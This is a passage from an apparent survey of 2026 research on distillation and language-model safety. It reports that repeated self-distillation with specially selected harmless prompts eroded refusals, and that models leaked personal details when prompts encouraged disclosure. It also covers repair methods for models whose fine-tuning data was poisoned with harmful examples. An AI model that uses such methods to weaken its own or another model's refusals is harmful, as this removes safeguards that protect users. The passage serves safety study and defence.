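When examples in the prompt encouraged disclosure, distilled models leaked personal details 50% of the time, compared with 97% for ordinary assistants. These figures average over different released models, so the difference can't be attributed to the training method alone. Kini and colleagues suggest that models which drift further from the assistant, as measured by KL divergence, lose more of its safety habits. That fits the SFT results, but on the toxicity prompts the distilled model had drifted slightly further than the one trained with reinforcement learning, even though distilled models were on average much less toxic than the reinforcement learning group.

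### Repeated self-distillation

In self-distillation, the teacher is the student with extra text in its context. The supervised half of Constitutional AI works roughly this way, and it made models safer. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeated self-distillation many times, using each updated model as the next teacher and a harmless remark as the extra text. Most of their experiments used 20 harmful requests, all of which the original model had handled safely.

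In the worst case, compliance on SORRY-Bench, whose questions were not in the training set, rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B. Scores on mathematics and instruction following held up. On-policy versions raised compliance less, mostly to around 50% and to 73% at most. Across the Qwen3 family, the increase in compliance grew with model size, from zero at 0.6 billion parameters to 64 points at 32 billion. This is worrying because most safety failures in this section have been measured only on small models.

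Harmless prompts can also cause misalignment. Random ones caused none, but ones that the researchers had specially selected raised compliance to between 53% and 83%. A developer who uses a random set of harmless prompts is therefore unlikely to run into the problem, but checking each prompt for harm would not rule it out.

When the researchers added the remarks to the original model's prompts, compliance stayed level or fell. This is evidence against the simple explanation that the remark makes the model slightly more compliant and repetition multiplies the effect. The researchers hypothesize, but have not established, that the remark slightly shifts the probabilities of a response's first few tokens, where much of a model's refusal training seems to act, and that each round amplifies the shift. The changes did concentrate in those tokens, and a control remark that told the model to decline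 did not cause the same increase in compliance.

### Safety teachers

If training on harmless data weakens a model's refusals, a developer can add harmful prompts and assign them to a teacher that handles them well. Production pipelines with a specialist teacher for alignment already do something like this. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea to repair models after someone has mixed harmful examples into their fine-tuning data. The student learns from the original safe model on harmful prompts and from the damaged model, which still has the skill learned in fine-tuning, on task prompts. Despite the title, the published algorithm applies the loss to stored examples and has no step in which the student generates its own.

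The table gives the percentage of 700 harmful requests that the models answered harmfully when the task was writing database queries. The ranges cover three formats for the harmful training data.

| Model | Damaged | Repaired, chat format | Original, chat format | Repaired, plain text | Original, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62–65 | 2 | 2 | 19–28 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60–62 | 7–11 | 9 | 23–28 | 30 |
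| Gemma 2 9B | 62–63 | 5–6 | 2 | 7–12 | 7 |

The repair brings the student roughly back to its safety teacher's level, including the teacher's weakness on plain text. In the chat format, query accuracy stayed at 60% to 72%, about the same as in the damaged models. In plain text, it fell to between 46% and 59% when the harmful data had used another format. Four other repair methods often reduced it far more in that case. The method needs a clean copy of the original model and a label for each training prompt. The damage it repaired came from LoRA fine-tuning.

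Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, used a much cruder teacher, a copy of the model altered so that it refuses everything. To stop the student from learning to do the same, they trained on only 100 harmful prompts and compared the two models on just 50 tokens associated with refusal. The sum

$$\sum_{v\in S}\pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

over a small set $S$ isn't a full KL divergence. It is lowest when the student gives each token $1/e$, or about 37%, of the teacher's probability, so the student doesn't have to copy the teacher's blanket refusals. Averaged over seven benchmarks, successful attacks fell from 2.9% to 0.9% on Qwen3 4B and from 4.6% to 1.5% on Qwen2.5 7B. The gains on two Llama models were small, from 5.3% to 4.1% and from 3.8% to 3.5%. Average capability changed by less than one point on all four. These models were already quite safe, so the results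 say little about repairing badly damaged ones.

Another approach checks the student after distillation. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to teach models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to judge when a question calls for treating demographic groups differently. Training on the teacher's explanations made the students' answers more accurate, but it also made some of their explanations more prejudiced. The researchers compared each explanation with the original model's, had the teacher write safer versions of those that had got worse, and trained the student on these. In Llama 3 8B, this reduced the number of worsened explanations by 73%, while accuracy stayed far above the original model's. However, the paper describes finding the worsened explanations on the test prompts and then training on those same prompts, so the reduction on new prompts could be smaller.

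Safety teachers used only on harmful requests may do little against imprinting, because it changed how students weighed harm in their decisions without consistently changing their refusals. The better remedy for imprinting is to change the teacher answers that students train on. When Tang and Yen replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's, harm avoidance rose and accuracy did not change significantly.
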